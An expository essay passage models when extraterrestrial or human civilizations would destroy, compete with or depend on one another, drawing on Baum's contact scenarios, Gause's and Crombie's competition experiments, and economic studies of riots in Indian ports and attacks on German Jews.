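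A universalist may attack a civilization that it thinks does more harm than good, even if it doesn't want that civilization's resources. D is then negative, so −D adds to G.

Extraterrestrials who value ecosystems might reach this conclusion about humanity. Suppose human activity destroys 80 units more ecosystem value than it creates, exchange is worth nothing, and an attack costs 40. Then G = 80 − 40 = 40, although R is zero. The attackers would have to remove the humans without ruining the ecosystems, which would probably raise C. They would also have to consider Baum's earlier point that humans might one day carry ecosystems to other planets, which would make D positive in the long run.

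Baum and colleagues consider such extraterrestrials at least conceivable because some humans have argued that the Earth would be better off without people. They add that observers on other planets could detect how greenhouse gases change the composition of the atmosphere. They therefore advise against sending messages that show rapid environmental damage, but also against denying the damage, in case the extraterrestrials already know about it.

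Other universalists might value civilizations themselves, and want as many or as varied a set of them as possible. They would normally want humanity to survive, but might destroy it if they expected it to spread through the galaxy and destroy other civilizations, as humans have already destroyed many species on Earth. They could do this even if humanity posed no threat to them.

The scenario in which extraterrestrials attack because of greenhouse gas emissions was one of many in the paper, but it received far more attention than the others. Baum recalls in *Media Page* that a *Guardian* article set off about a week of coverage in August 2011, much of it about this scenario. The newspaper's sub-heading wrongly called the paper a NASA report, and some websites complained that NASA was wasting its money. One of the three researchers held a post at NASA, but the three wrote the paper in their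 spare time.

Shared resources still matter here, though indirectly. The attackers don't need what humanity has, but they expect humanity to take what other civilizations need. If those civilizations all lived on gas giants and humans only ever wanted rocky planets, human expansion would threaten them much less, and D would be less likely to be negative.

### Civilizations with more suffering than happiness

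A universalist that values happiness might also decide that a civilization contains so much suffering that it would be better for it not to exist. Baum and colleagues do not discuss this case, but philosophers have discussed a version of it on Earth.

Knutsson (2019) examines what he calls elimination arguments against utilitarian theories. Negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimize suffering, seems to imply that it would be right to kill everyone painlessly, even in a paradise with a little suffering. People often reject the theory for this reason and prefer traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight. Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism also implies that killing everyone would be right if future suffering would outweigh future happiness, or if happier beings would replace those killed.

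Whether life on Earth contains more suffering than happiness depends heavily on animals. Knutsson cites an agricultural economist, F. Bailey Norwood, and an animal welfare expert, Sara Shields, who rated farm animals' lives on a scale from −10 to 10. Norwood gave beef cattle 6 and caged laying hens −8, while Shields gave them 2 and −7. They differed by 11 points on chickens raised for meat, which Norwood rated 3 and Shields rated −8. If experts can disagree this much about one kind of animal, extraterrestrials with unfamiliar bodies and minds would have trouble judging all life on a planet.

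They would also have to decide whose suffering they wanted to end. Destroying humanity would close the farms. But Knutsson points out that it would also leave more room for wild animals, many of which die young, and remove the only species that might help them. If the attackers killed every sentient being, suffering could evolve again. D for human civilization may therefore be quite different from D for life on Earth.

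The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* puts the probability that human space colonization would cause more suffering than it reduces at about 70 per cent. This personal estimate ignores happiness, so it is closer to what a negative utilitarian would want to know than to D for a universalist that counts both happiness and suffering. A post on the Uehiro Centre's blog makes a weaker claim, that it is at least arguable that the end of sentient life on Earth would be no worse than its continuing as it is.

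Bernard Williams, who defended loyalty to humans, thought that an impartial view of suffering led to absurd results. Grau explains that Williams imagined an observer who took on all the suffering in the world, and concluded that this would be unendurable and that anyone guided by it would want to "annihilate the planet". Savulescu and Singer reply that a fair observer would take on the happiness as well. Grau thinks this misses the point, because a sane and decent person who felt all that suffering would find little consolation in the pleasures.

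Williams also asked what people should do if wiser and better extraterrestrials decided that the universe would be better without us. Singer answers that if a fair-minded and well-informed judge found no other way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should side with what is right rather than with our species, though he calls the situation fanciful. Savulescu suggests that self-interest could justify resisting. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams had asked whether an impartial *morality* could justify resistance.

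### The case for preventive destruction

Preventive destruction has a serious argument behind it when many other civilizations are at stake. Suppose the attackers value each civilization at 100 units and think there is a probability p that a young civilization will grow up to destroy 20 others. If nobody can use its resources or trade with it, D = 100 − 2,000p. With an attack cost of 40,

G = 2,000p − 140

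which is positive if p is above 0.07. An attack would therefore pay even if the young civilization would most likely have been harmless. Waiting for better evidence might make things worse, because, as Baum and colleagues note, a civilization may become harder to destroy as it expands.

Knutsson lends this reasoning some support by saying that killing to prevent worse things is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a police officer shoots someone about to seriously harm members of the public. But the officer can see what the person is about to do, while the extraterrestrials would be acting on a forecast about people who are mostly not yet born. At p = 0.1, nine out of ten of the civilizations they destroyed would have harmed no one.

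The forecast would be poor. Extraterrestrials 50 light years away would see humanity as it was 50 years ago, and an attack could not arrive for at least another 50, so by then their information would be at least a century old. They would know about humanity's recent growth but not whether it would last. Baum and colleagues doubt that any civilization can keep expanding exponentially through the galaxy, and if they are right, p is lower than early growth suggests.

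A positive G means only that destruction is better than doing nothing, and the attackers would have other options. Baum and colleagues say that extraterrestrials who value civilizations would ideally want humanity to change its ways, and would attack only if they doubted that it could. The paper also describes a first message that tells younger civilizations how to avoid technological catastrophe, and observers who wait to see whether humanity becomes sustainable by itself. The table compares some responses for p = 0.1, assuming that a warning would halve the risk and that confining the civilization to its own planetary system (containment) would remove it.

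| Response | Value of the young civilization | Expected loss to others | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 200 | 0 | −100 |
| Destroy it | 0 | 0 | 40 | −40 |
| Warn it | 100 | 100 | 5 | −5 |
| Contain it | 100 | 0 | 60 | 40 |

Destruction is better than doing nothing but worse than either of the other responses. With these numbers, a warning is better than destruction if it reduces the risk by about a third, and containment is better if it costs less than 140.

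A defender of preventive destruction could answer that a warning might lead the young civilization to hide or arm itself, and that containment might have to last for millions of years. These points are fair if the two civilizations are nearly equal in power. If the attackers are far more advanced, as Baum and colleagues expect, they can watch longer and still intervene later. Much therefore depends on how quickly the young civilization would catch up.

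The other two motives could also lead to milder responses. Extraterrestrials who cared about ecosystems could teach humans to look after them, and those who cared about suffering could try to relieve it. The Center on Long-Term Risk article discusses the philosopher David Pearce's idea of "cosmic rescue missions", probes sent to other planets to help wild animals there. It objects that no one has found any extraterrestrials, so there may not be vast numbers of them to help. That is a good reason for humans not to count on such missions, but it wouldn't apply to extraterrestrials who had already found Earth. They would still need to understand life on Earth well enough to help, and to keep committing resources to it.

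Destroying a civilization also prevents any good it would have done later. A civilization that might destroy 20 others as it expands might instead found new ones, or protect existing ones from some other danger. If the probability that it would found 20 civilizations that would not otherwise exist is 0.1, this cancels the expected loss in the example, and D returns to 100. An attacker who counts only the possible harms will overestimate G. An attacker that values variety, however, may not accept a new civilization as a replacement for a lost one.

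Knutsson describes another reason for restraint from non-causal decision theory, which considers what a choice reveals about how similar agents would choose, even if the choice has no effect on them. A very large universe may contain many civilizations in similar situations. If one decides to destroy a neighbour for the greater good, it has some evidence that others would do the same, including some whose idea of the greater good it would hate. Philosophers disagree about how much weight this deserves, since many think that only the effects of a choice should count.

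The attackers would also have to apply their test to themselves. A civilization that destroys others whenever p is above 0.07 endangers every young civilization it finds, and most of those it destroys are harmless. Other universalists who valued civilizations might decide that D was negative for the protector.

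## Laboratory species that compete for the same food

A civilization can also ruin a neighbour without deciding to attack, by using up what they both need. Biologists have watched species do this to each other in test tubes and jars of flour.

### Eight kinds of interaction

In *Xenology* (1979), Robert Freitas applied this part of ecology to extraterrestrials. He took a table of interactions between populations by the ecologist Eric Pianka and gave an example among civilizations for each entry. The table marks a population with a plus if it gains from the other's presence, a minus if it loses, and a zero if it is unaffected. The signs can pair in six ways, two of which have two names each.

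| Signs | Name | Freitas's example |
|---|---|---|
| −, − | Competition | Two civilizations want the matter and energy of the same star system |
| −, + | Predation | A civilization destroys others and uses their planets and technology |
| −, + | Parasitism | Conquerors enslave a population and make it dismantle its own planet |
| −, 0 | Amensalism | An advanced civilization swats another away as a nuisance |
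| 0, 0 | Neutralism | Two civilizations agree on a neutral zone and expand in other directions |
| +, 0 | Commensalism | A galactic civilization lets a small planetary one use its library |
| +, + | Cooperation | Two civilizations trade, exchange culture or conquer others together |
| +, + | Mutualism | One civilization feeds both, the other protects both, and neither can live alone |

Cooperation and mutualism are both forms of symbiosis, and differ in whether the partners could survive apart. Neutralism is mutual indifference. Freitas's example is two civilizations that stop fighting and draw a border, which fits badly because each still keeps the other out of space that both could use. They have limited their competition without removing its cause.

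The signs describe effects, not motives. Freitas calls war the most extreme form of competition, yet he classifies a civilization that destroys others for their resources as a predator. The difference depends on whether the winner ends up better off than if the other civilization had never existed. Capturing a finished fleet makes it better off, which is predation, but if it only recovers metals it would have mined anyway, the conflict is competition.

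Unlike a competitor, a parasite has a reason to keep the other species alive. Freitas's slave-owning conquerors would lose their workforce if they killed everyone. In the formula for the net gain from destruction, S is positive for them, even though the exchange is forced and only one side benefits.

### The Lotka–Volterra equations

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed the standard model of competition in the 1920s and 1930s. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Moscow biologist G. F. Gause built it up from the growth of a single species. He put five *Paramecium caudatum*, single-celled animals that eat bacteria, into half a cubic centimetre of liquid and counted their descendants each day. His fitted curve rises to about 20 animals after one day, 137 after two, 319 after three and 369 after four, then levels off at 375.

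Ecologists call this upper limit the carrying capacity, K. If N is the number of animals and r is the rate at which each would multiply with unlimited room, the population grows at the rate

dN/dt = rN(K − N)/K

A second species takes up some of the room. The equations for two species are

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(K₁ − N₁ − αN₂)/K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(K₂ − N₂ − βN₁)/K₂

The competition coefficient α is the number of places for species 1 that one individual of species 2 takes up, and β is the reverse. Gause explained that the coefficient is zero if the species occupy different niches, and near 1 if they occupy the same niche and use it similarly. It can be far above 1 if one species is wasteful. The coefficient therefore depends on both how far the species' resources overlap and how much each individual consumes, so a neighbour that shares only a few of a civilization's resources could still do it great harm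 by consuming those few heavily.

Whether the two species can live together depends on whether each can recover when it is rare. Suppose species 2 has the place to itself and has grown to K₂ when a few individuals of species 1 arrive. N₁ is close to zero, so the bracket in the first equation is K₁ − αK₂, and the newcomers increase only if α is less than K₁/K₂. By the same argument, a few individuals of species 2 can increase among a full population of species 1 only if β is less than K₂/K₁. Stable coexistence requires both:

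α < K₁/K₂ and β < K₂/K₁

In words, each species has to hold back its own growth more than it holds back the other's. The numbers then settle where both brackets are zero, which gives

N₁ = (K₁ − αK₂)/(1 − αβ) and N₂ = (K₂ − βK₁)/(1 − αβ)

If only one species can increase when rare, it displaces the other whatever their starting numbers. If neither can, the outcome depends on the starting numbers, and a species with a large enough head start displaces the other.

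The arithmetic is simplest when the species are equal, with K = 100 for both and the same coefficient α in each direction. Each then settles at 100/(1 + α) as long as α is between −1 and 1. The last two columns of the table show what would happen if one species were removed and the other returned to 100.

| Coefficient | Number of each | Total | Change for the survivor | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
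| −0.5 | 200 | 400 | −100 | −300 |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 0 | −100 |
| 0.5 | about 67 | about 133 | about +33 | about −33 |
| 1.5 | 100 of one, none of the other | 100 | (already alone) | (already alone) |

If the two populations were civilizations and each individual had the same intrinsic value, the fourth column would show a selfish civilization's gain from destroying the other, before subtracting losses from the attack, and the fifth would show a universalist one's gain. At a coefficient of 0.5, only the selfish civilization would gain. At exactly 1, the place holds 100 individuals in any mixture, so a universalist would not care about the mixture. Above 1, competition alone eliminates one species, and if growth rates are equal, the species that starts with more individuals survives.

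A negative coefficient means that each species increases the number of the other that can survive. At −0.5, each individual allows half an additional member of the other species to survive, so both populations can reach 200, compared with 100 alone. This is cooperation in Freitas's sense rather than mutualism, because either species could still live without the other.

The model breaks down as the coefficient approaches −1. At −0.9 it gives 1,000 of each, at −0.99 it gives 10,000, and at −1 both populations grow without limit. This happens because it assumes that every additional neighbour helps as much as the first. Real partners eventually run short of something that neither can supply, so in a realistic model of symbiosis the benefit must level off.

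### Gause's *Paramecium* experiments

Gause wanted to know whether two species that were using up a fixed daily ration of food would settle into a balance, or whether one would completely displace the other. He tested *P. caudatum* against a smaller relative, *Paramecium aurelia*.

In the first series he used tubes holding 5 cubic centimetres of salt solution. He put 20 animals of a single species into each of seven tubes, and 20 of each species into three others. Every day for 25 days he stirred each tube, took out a tenth of the contents, counted the animals in it and destroyed them. He then gave the remaining animals a fresh ration of bacteria, which did not multiply in the solution. An average *P. aurelia* has about 39 per cent of the volume of a *P. caudatum*, so he compared the species by volume, with one *P. caudatum* as the unit.

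*P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* both grew in the mixed tubes until about the eighth day, when they had taken up all the food. *P. caudatum* then dwindled. Gause repeated the experiment with fewer bacteria and a more suitable acidity, to make sure that food limited growth. Grown alone, *P. aurelia* reached a volume of 105 and *P. caudatum* 64. With twice as much food, they reached 195 and 137.

On the fifth day, the mixed tubes with the smaller ration held about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. The same ration supported 105 units of *P. aurelia* alone or 64 of *P. caudatum* alone, so a unit of *P. caudatum* used 1.64 times as much food as a unit of *P. aurelia*. The mixture was therefore equivalent to 65 + 1.64 × 25 = 106 units of *P. aurelia*, which is about as many as the food could support.

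Gause used these food ratios, 1.64 and 0.61, as his competition coefficients. They equal K₁/K₂ and K₂/K₁, so they just fail the condition for stable coexistence. With these coefficients, the equations alone would leave the two species at whatever mixture they had reached when the food ran out.

The daily sampling gave *P. aurelia* an advantage. Removing a tenth of each species leaves 58.5 units of *P. aurelia* and 22.5 of *P. caudatum*. *P. aurelia* multiplies faster, at a fitted rate of 1.12 a day against 0.79, so it takes more than its share of the freed food. If the two regrow until the tube is full again, the equations give about 65.9 and 24.5. Each further round of sampling and regrowth shifts the mixture further toward *P. aurelia*. Gause used the equations only to predict which species would win, and left the speed of displacement to later research. In his experiments with this pair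 in these media, one species always displaced the other entirely.

Gause's experiment is a nearly pure case of one species displacing another without either attacking the other. He killed a tenth of both populations every day, and *P. caudatum* died out because *P. aurelia* ate the food it needed to replace its losses.

For the first day or two, however, *P. caudatum* grew better with *P. aurelia* than alone, with a coefficient near −1, while *P. aurelia* suffered slightly. Gause thought that *P. caudatum* did badly when there were too many bacteria for each animal, and that *P. aurelia* helped by eating some of them. The benefit disappeared as food ran short. Two civilizations that met while resources were plentiful might likewise find each other useful and later become competitors, even if their needs stayed the same.

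The winner also depended on the conditions. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media on the growth of a mixed population*, found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster under their conditions, while *P. aurelia* was better at withstanding waste products. *P. aurelia* had grown faster in Gause's earlier tubes, which he explained by bacterial waste holding *P. caudatum* back. *P. caudatum* therefore has the advantage where quick use of food matters most, and *P. aurelia* where waste builds up.

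In Gause's experiments, two kinds of yeast competed mainly through their waste. They stopped growing before they ran out of sugar, because the alcohol they produced killed their young buds. In tubes with little oxygen, a unit of *Schizosaccharomyces* limited the growth of *Saccharomyces* 3.15 times as much as a unit of *Saccharomyces* did. It produced about 2.2 times as much alcohol per unit, so alcohol accounted for much of the harm, and Gause suspected that other waste products caused the rest. Two neighbours with ample food can therefore still compete for a clean place to live, and any count of their shared resources should include it.

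### Feeding in different places

Gause found a different outcome when *P. aurelia* was paired with *Paramecium bursaria*. He described this mixed population in *The Principles of Biocoenology* (1936), having first reported it in a 1935 book. They ate a mixture of bacteria, which floated in the upper part of the liquid, and yeast, which settled on the bottom. *P. aurelia* made better use of the bacteria, *P. bursaria* made better use of the yeast, and the two persisted together. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook illustration of Gause's work, shows that *P. caudatum* could also live with *P. bursaria*, although it died out with *P. aurelia*.

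If someone added too many of one species or removed some of the other, the mixture usually returned to its former proportions. Gause distinguished this stability, which comes from each species having an advantage in its own niche, from "symbiotic" stability, which comes from one or both species helping the other. He also found that, from some starting mixtures, waste products affected *P. aurelia* so strongly that the old balance did not return.

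Both species could live anywhere in the tube, but they fed in separate parts. Gause attributed this to competition, which pushed each species into the part where it did best. Where each one fed would therefore have been a poor guide to what it could use.

In another of his experiments, he grew nine species together in liquids of different acidity. *P. bursaria* did poorly in the least acidic one because another species, *Holosticha*, kept it out. When it grew there alone, it reached 86 animals per half cubic centimetre in a week, exactly as many as in the most acidic liquid. The mixture was therefore a misleading guide to which liquids suited it. Two civilizations that lived peacefully on different kinds of planet might likewise each be able to use the other's planets if they became free. R, the amount of shared resource, would then be larger than it looked.

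### Flour beetles and glass tubing

Competitive exclusion is the principle that two species cannot coexist unless their niches differ. Freitas illustrates it with two beetles that live in flour. *Tribolium* drives out *Oryzaephilus* in plain flour, but both survive if the flour contains fine glass tubing. The zoologist A. C. Crombie reported the original experiment in *Further experiments on insect competition* (1946), and it involved much more violence than Freitas's summary suggests.

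Crombie regularly moved the insects to fresh flour, so they did not run out of food. He sifted out and counted the eggs, larvae, pupae and adults. Even when a species lived alone, its numbers levelled off because adults and larvae ate the eggs and pupae, and more than 99 per cent of the young died before becoming adults. In mixed cultures, the two species ate each other's young, and *Tribolium*, the more voracious, won.

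The glass tubes were wide enough for *Oryzaephilus* larvae to crawl in and pupate, but too narrow for adult *Tribolium* and their large larvae. *Oryzaephilus* survived with this shelter, and also in wheat without any tubing. The balance the two species reached didn't depend on how many of each Crombie started with.

The tubing separated the two species only at the stage when one was defenceless, and both still ate the same flour. A weaker civilization might similarly survive beside a stronger one that needed all the same resources, if it had a refuge the stronger one could not reach. Resource overlap would still give the stronger side a motive to attack, but C, the cost of an attack, would be too high.

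Crombie calculated competition coefficients from his counts, and in every experiment the Lotka–Volterra equations gave the balance that the beetles had reached. He warned that the biological assumptions behind the equations were not strictly true of these insects. Similar equations had also fitted Gause's animals, which starved each other, whereas Crombie's beetles ate each other. A coefficient measures how much one population harms another, not how, so a good fit can't show whether one attacked the other.

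### Exceptions to competitive exclusion

The condition for coexistence combines how much the species overlap with how unequal they are as competitors, and later coexistence theory separates the two. If both competition coefficients are 0.5, two species can coexist as long as neither carrying capacity is more than twice the other. At 0.9, the capacities have to be within about 11 per cent of each other. Two civilizations would probably be very unequal. If one could support ten times as many individuals as its neighbour in the same region, the neighbour would survive only if each of those individuals took up less than a tenth of the room that one of the neighbour's own does.

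The principle also has a mathematical exception. Armstrong and McGehee (1980) reviewed proofs that two species can coexist on one resource, even in a constant and uniform environment, if their numbers keep rising and falling. One species may do better when the resource is plentiful and the other when it is scarce, so neither stays ahead. The older result still holds for populations whose numbers stay fixed.

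Flour beetles may be a real example. In 1960s experiments on two species of *Tribolium*, one species eliminated the other in every culture but one, where both were still alive after 960 days. Edmunds and Cushing (2003), in *Park's Tribolium Competition Experiments*, propose an explanation in which the same two species can end up in any of three stable states, depending on where they start. Either species may survive alone, or both may persist in a cycle that alternates between two levels.

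A second explanation is that the beetles evolved. Science News' *Mathematicians show how beetles can share a niche* reports that Cushing and other colleagues added evolution to the equations and found that it could sometimes lead the two species to coexist within a few dozen generations. Rael, Vincent and Cushing (2011), in *Competitive outcomes changed by evolution*, conclude that models of population growth alone cannot determine which species wins when the competitors are evolving. One beetle culture is too little evidence to choose between the two explanations. The second suggests more about civilizations, because technology can change which resources they use much faster than evolution can for beetles, although the change could as easily increase the overlap between two civilizations as reduce it.

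It is also uncertain how often competition matters outside the laboratory. *The Controversy over Interspecific Competition* (Schoener, 1982) describes a dispute among ecologists that included Wiens's 1977 argument that substantial competition between many species was intermittent and perhaps even rare. Gause guaranteed scarcity in his tubes by supplying a fixed ration to animals that multiplied until they had used it up. A civilization that limited its own numbers might never fill the space it had.

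### From species to civilizations

Displacement does not favour the civilization that would make the best use of a resource. *P. aurelia* won in Gause's tubes because it replaced its losses faster. Suppose a universalist observer valued each unit of *P. caudatum* twice as highly as a unit of *P. aurelia*. The tube would be worth 128 with *P. caudatum* alone, 115 with the mixture of the fifth day, and 105 once *P. aurelia* had taken over. The observer would want to stop the displacement, although neither species had done anything resembling an attack on the other.

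Displacement can also happen where the formula for destruction predicts peace. Suppose the two equal populations with a coefficient of 0.5 are selfish civilizations. Each would gain about 33 by removing the other, so neither would attack if it would lose 40 by doing so. But one of them might expand its use of the shared resource until each of its members took up 1.2 of the other's places instead of 0.5. If the expanding civilization's own carrying capacity stayed at 100, the other would run out of resources and disappear, and the expanding civilization would gain the same 33 without a war.

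Species cannot choose how strongly they compete. *P. aurelia* could not decide to leave some bacteria for its competitor or offer it something in return, and neither species valued the other's survival. Civilizations could do all of these things, so their coefficients would depend partly on policy. A universalist could deliberately use less of what its neighbour needed. Two selfish civilizations could agree to divide a planetary system before either had lost anything, much as *P. aurelia* and *P. bursaria* divided the tube.

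Freitas doubted that anyone could put reliable numbers into such a model. He expected the facts about an alien society to be incomplete and ambiguous at first contact, and reported that most people working on the question preferred a qualitative approach. Even good data on each civilization in isolation might not be enough. Gause calculated the coefficients 1.64 and 0.61 from populations he had grown separately, but they did not describe the first days of the mixed culture, when *P. caudatum* benefited from its competitor.

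The ability to choose also makes displacement more dangerous. *P. caudatum* could not recognize that another species was using up its food. A civilization in the same position might recognize this early and choose to fight while it could still win, even if its neighbour meant it no harm.

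## Human communities that compete or depend on each other

People can recognise when a rival is using up what they need and when a neighbour is useful to them. If the formula for the net gain from destruction is roughly right, human communities should fight more where they compete and less where they depend on each other. Economists have tested versions of this idea by studying Hindus and Muslims in Indian towns, Christians and Jews in German cities, and herders and farmers in Africa. They couldn't run experiments like Gause's, so they compared places that history or the weather had made different, and their results are only as reliable as those comparisons.

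### When exchange protects the weaker side

Mobs and governments have repeatedly attacked trading minorities, such as Jews in Europe, ethnic Chinese in Indonesia and South Asians in East Africa. These attacks conflict with Montesquieu's 1748 argument that trade makes people gentle. Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, uses a model to work out when trade protects a minority.

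In the model, locals have most of their property and connections in one town, while nonlocals have contacts elsewhere and can leave more easily. In each period, everyone decides whether to stay, whether to produce something for exchange, and whether to attack someone they meet. An attack destroys some wealth, but it lets a strong person rob a weaker one or scare him away.

If locals and nonlocals sell the same thing, a strong local who attacks a nonlocal gains the victim's property and also gets rid of a competitor if the victim leaves town. Weak locals make poorer targets because they have nowhere else to go. If the nonlocals sell something that the locals need and can't make, driving them out raises its price, and the attacker has to pay that higher price in every later period.

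Exchange therefore protects a minority best when the majority can neither seize what the minority contributes nor learn to provide it. Suppose a stronger group gains 30 units from exchange with a weaker one, and could get 50 by driving the weaker group out and taking what it has. Leaving aside the cost of fighting, a selfish group would find that

G = 50 − 30 = 20

and attack. But suppose that 40 of the 50 units depend on a skill, such as knowing whom to trust in a distant port. The attackers can take the ships but not the skill, so those 40 units vanish when the owners flee. Then

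G = 10 − 30 = −20

and the stronger group does better to go on trading.

The skill protects its owners only while nobody else has it. If the stronger group's own members learn enough to supply 25 of the 30 units themselves, the group loses only 5 by driving the others out, and G = 10 − 5 = 5. If the new traders would also earn 15 more without the competition, G rises to 20.

The two sides also need a peaceful way to share the gains. Suppose exchange creates 60 units, which they have so far split evenly. If a few families in the weaker group control the trade and keep 55, the stronger group gets only 5. If those families put 20 of their extra 25 units into houses and silver, the stronger group could seize 30 units instead of 10, and G = 30 − 5 = 25, even though the families' skill is as hard to take or copy as before.

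| Situation | What the attackers gain | Exchange they lose | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can seize everything | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| They can't seize the skill | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| They can't seize the skill but can copy it | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| They have copied it and want to remove a competitor | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| They can't seize or copy it, but a few families keep most of the gains | 30 | 5 | 25 |

A crisis makes robbery more tempting, because people who may not survive the year care less about future trade. If 25 of the 30 units of exchange in the second row came in later years, a stronger group that ignored those years would compare 10 units of loot with 5 units of exchange, and attack.

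The weaker group's ability to leave matters too. If that group had to stay, the stronger one could rob it and then keep trading with it, or force it to work, as the slave-owning conquerors do in Freitas's *Xenology*.

### Hindus and Muslims in India's medieval ports

According to Jha, Muslim traders on the Indian Ocean met all of these conditions from about the eighth century to the seventeenth. The Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, created the world's largest textile market, which only Muslims could attend. A Hindu ruler could seize a Muslim merchant's ship but not his access to Mecca. Hindu merchants could copy an overland trade network by dividing the route into short stages and taking over one each, but most sea crossings can't be divided this way. Any Muslim, including a recent convert, could follow the pilgrimage routes and start trading, so the traders competed with each other and local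 people got better prices.

Some Hindu authorities evidently saw the value of Muslim traders. In 1026 the Afghan ruler Mahmud of Ghazni sacked Somnath, a major centre of Hindu pilgrimage, and killed a great many of its people. In 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple granted some of its land to a Muslim trader from Hormuz so that he could settle in the neighbouring port.

Europeans broke into this trade after 1498, and by the early eighteenth century Muslims no longer dominated it. Jha tested whether the old ports were still more peaceful long afterwards by using newspaper and official reports to compare the number of Hindu–Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950 in 59 former medieval ports and in other towns. Some of the other towns had natural harbours but had never become medieval ports.

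| | Medieval ports | All other towns | Other towns with natural harbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of towns | 59 | 476 | 53 |
| Average number of riots | 0.14 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Towns with at least one riot | 10% | 42% | 17% |

The ports had about an eighth as many riots as the other towns, but they were also smaller and nearer the sea. He therefore compared the 248 towns with complete records, adjusting for location, distance from the coast and rivers, and natural disasters. After these adjustments, the ports had about a fifth as many riots as the other towns (ratio 0.21, standard error 0.10, rough 95 per cent range from a twelfth to a half). The chance of having any riot during the century was 24 percentage points lower in the ports, with a standard error of 7 points.

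The comparison with natural harbours is weaker evidence. Nine of the 53 harbour towns had a riot, compared with six of the 59 ports, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The average number of riots differs much more, but riot counts vary so much among the harbour towns that one or a few very violent towns probably account for most of the difference.

Muslim traders might also have picked towns where people were already tolerant. To check this, Jha used medieval coastal inlets as a statistical instrument. Ships needed shelter from monsoon storms, so an inlet made a town more likely to become a port but presumably did not make its people more tolerant. If towns that became ports because of their inlets were also more peaceful later, the traders' preference for tolerant towns can't be the whole explanation. All of the estimates suggest that these ports were more peaceful, but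 several are very imprecise. For all 248 towns, the estimate is a 25-point reduction in the chance of a riot with a standard error of 54 points, which is compatible with a large reduction, no effect or an increase.

Other comparisons support his account better. Thirteen of the medieval ports had silted up by 1901, and these were 27 percentage points less likely to have a riot than similar towns, with a standard error of 11. Towns that were overseas ports in 1907 were no more peaceful than others, which suggests that modern sea trade does not explain the difference.

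A tradition of skilled crafts was associated with fewer riots in towns that had been medieval ports, but with about two extra riots in other towns. He explains that Hindu and Muslim artisans in many inland towns did the same kind of work and competed for the same rich customers, whereas those in the ports had more reason to specialize.

Surat and Ahmadabad, two cities in Gujarat less than 140 miles apart, illustrate the contrast between communities that depend on each other and communities that compete. Muslims make up 12 or 13 per cent of the population in both. Surat was the main port for pilgrims to Mecca under the Mughal emperors. Ahmadabad was a capital, where Hindus and Muslims competed for the patronage of the court and lived in separate walled quarters whose gates they barred at night. During the Gujarat riots of 2002, Ahmadabad had 24 days of rioting and more than 324 deaths, while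 a newspaper later called Surat an "oasis of peace". Two cities are weak evidence by themselves. Across India, Mughal mint towns, which were also centres of patronage, had about twice as many riots as similar towns. However, the difference is smaller and not statistically significant when towns are compared within the same province.

The ports' advantage shrank but did not disappear. Between 1950 and 1995 they had about 39 per cent as many riots as similar towns in the same state, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. By then most of the ports had had at least one riot since 1850.

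Exchange still protected people two centuries after the original advantage had gone. Jha suggests that this was because people in the ports had built customs and organizations to keep the peace, and these outlived the trade they were built for. The Bohras, a Muslim community descended partly from Hindu converts, take their name from the Gujarati verb "to trade". Their religious leader still advises members on which occupation to choose. Many sell hardware, glassware or leather, trades that higher-caste Hindus have customarily avoided. They also pay for clinics that serve their neighbours and send help after disasters and riots, whoever the victims are.

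A 2005 household survey suggests that the Bohras are not unique. In districts governed from a medieval port, Muslims were about 18 per cent of the urban population but close to 40 per cent of the small traders. Muslims in these districts were about as wealthy as non-Muslims, whereas Muslims in other towns were poorer than their neighbours. The share who said that there was a lot of conflict where they lived was also lower in the port districts than among Muslims in other towns, by 7 percentage points (standard error 3).

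### German Jews and Protestants after the Reformation

In medieval Germany, church law helped make Jews useful to their neighbours. The Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend money at interest. In 1215 it forbade Jews to charge immoderate interest, which in effect allowed them to charge a moderate rate. Jews were also more literate than Catholics, which helped them keep accounts and write contracts. In a historical survey of German Jewish communities, 71 per cent of the occupation entries for 1350 to 1519 are in lending and insurance.

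The Reformation, which began in 1517, made it easier for Protestants to compete with Jewish moneylenders. Protestant rulers tolerated lending at interest, John Calvin defended it, and Protestants also emphasized schooling more. Catholic leaders opposed such lending, and the catechism of the Council of Trent equated it with murder. Jewish lenders therefore lost their protected position in Protestant parts of Germany but kept it in Catholic parts.

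Becker and Pascali (2018), in *Religion, Division of Labor and Conflict*, compare what happened in the two parts. Their main sample has 1,298 cities that existed before 1500 and had a recorded Jewish presence at some time between 1300 and 1800. For each century from 1300 to 1700, they noted whether a city's people or rulers had killed or expelled Jews. This happened in 13 per cent of cases, counting each city in each century as one case.

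Before the Reformation, such attacks were more common in cities that would stay Catholic than in cities that would become Protestant. Afterwards, they were more common in the Protestant cities. Compared with the change in Catholic cities, the chance of an attack in Protestant cities rose by 5.2 percentage points per century. The gap between the two groups had not been changing in this way before 1517. Allowing for schools, wars or city size hardly changes the estimate.

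The economic explanation implies that the change should be greatest where Jews had been lending money, and it was. The shift towards Protestant cities was about 13 points larger in cities with evidence of Jewish lending before the Reformation than in cities without it, where there was practically no shift. *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict* (Becker and Pascali, 2019), the published version of the study, also reports a stronger shift where Jews were already established as lenders.

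Symbiosis may have done as much to keep the peace in Catholic cities as competition did to cause violence in Protestant ones. Among cities that depended mainly on trade and had Jewish lenders, the share with an attack on Jews in a given century rose from about 30 to 40 per cent if they became Protestant. If they stayed Catholic, it fell from about 40 to 10 per cent, which accounts for most of the difference between the two groups. In cities with little trade and no Jewish lending, the share hardly changed in either group.

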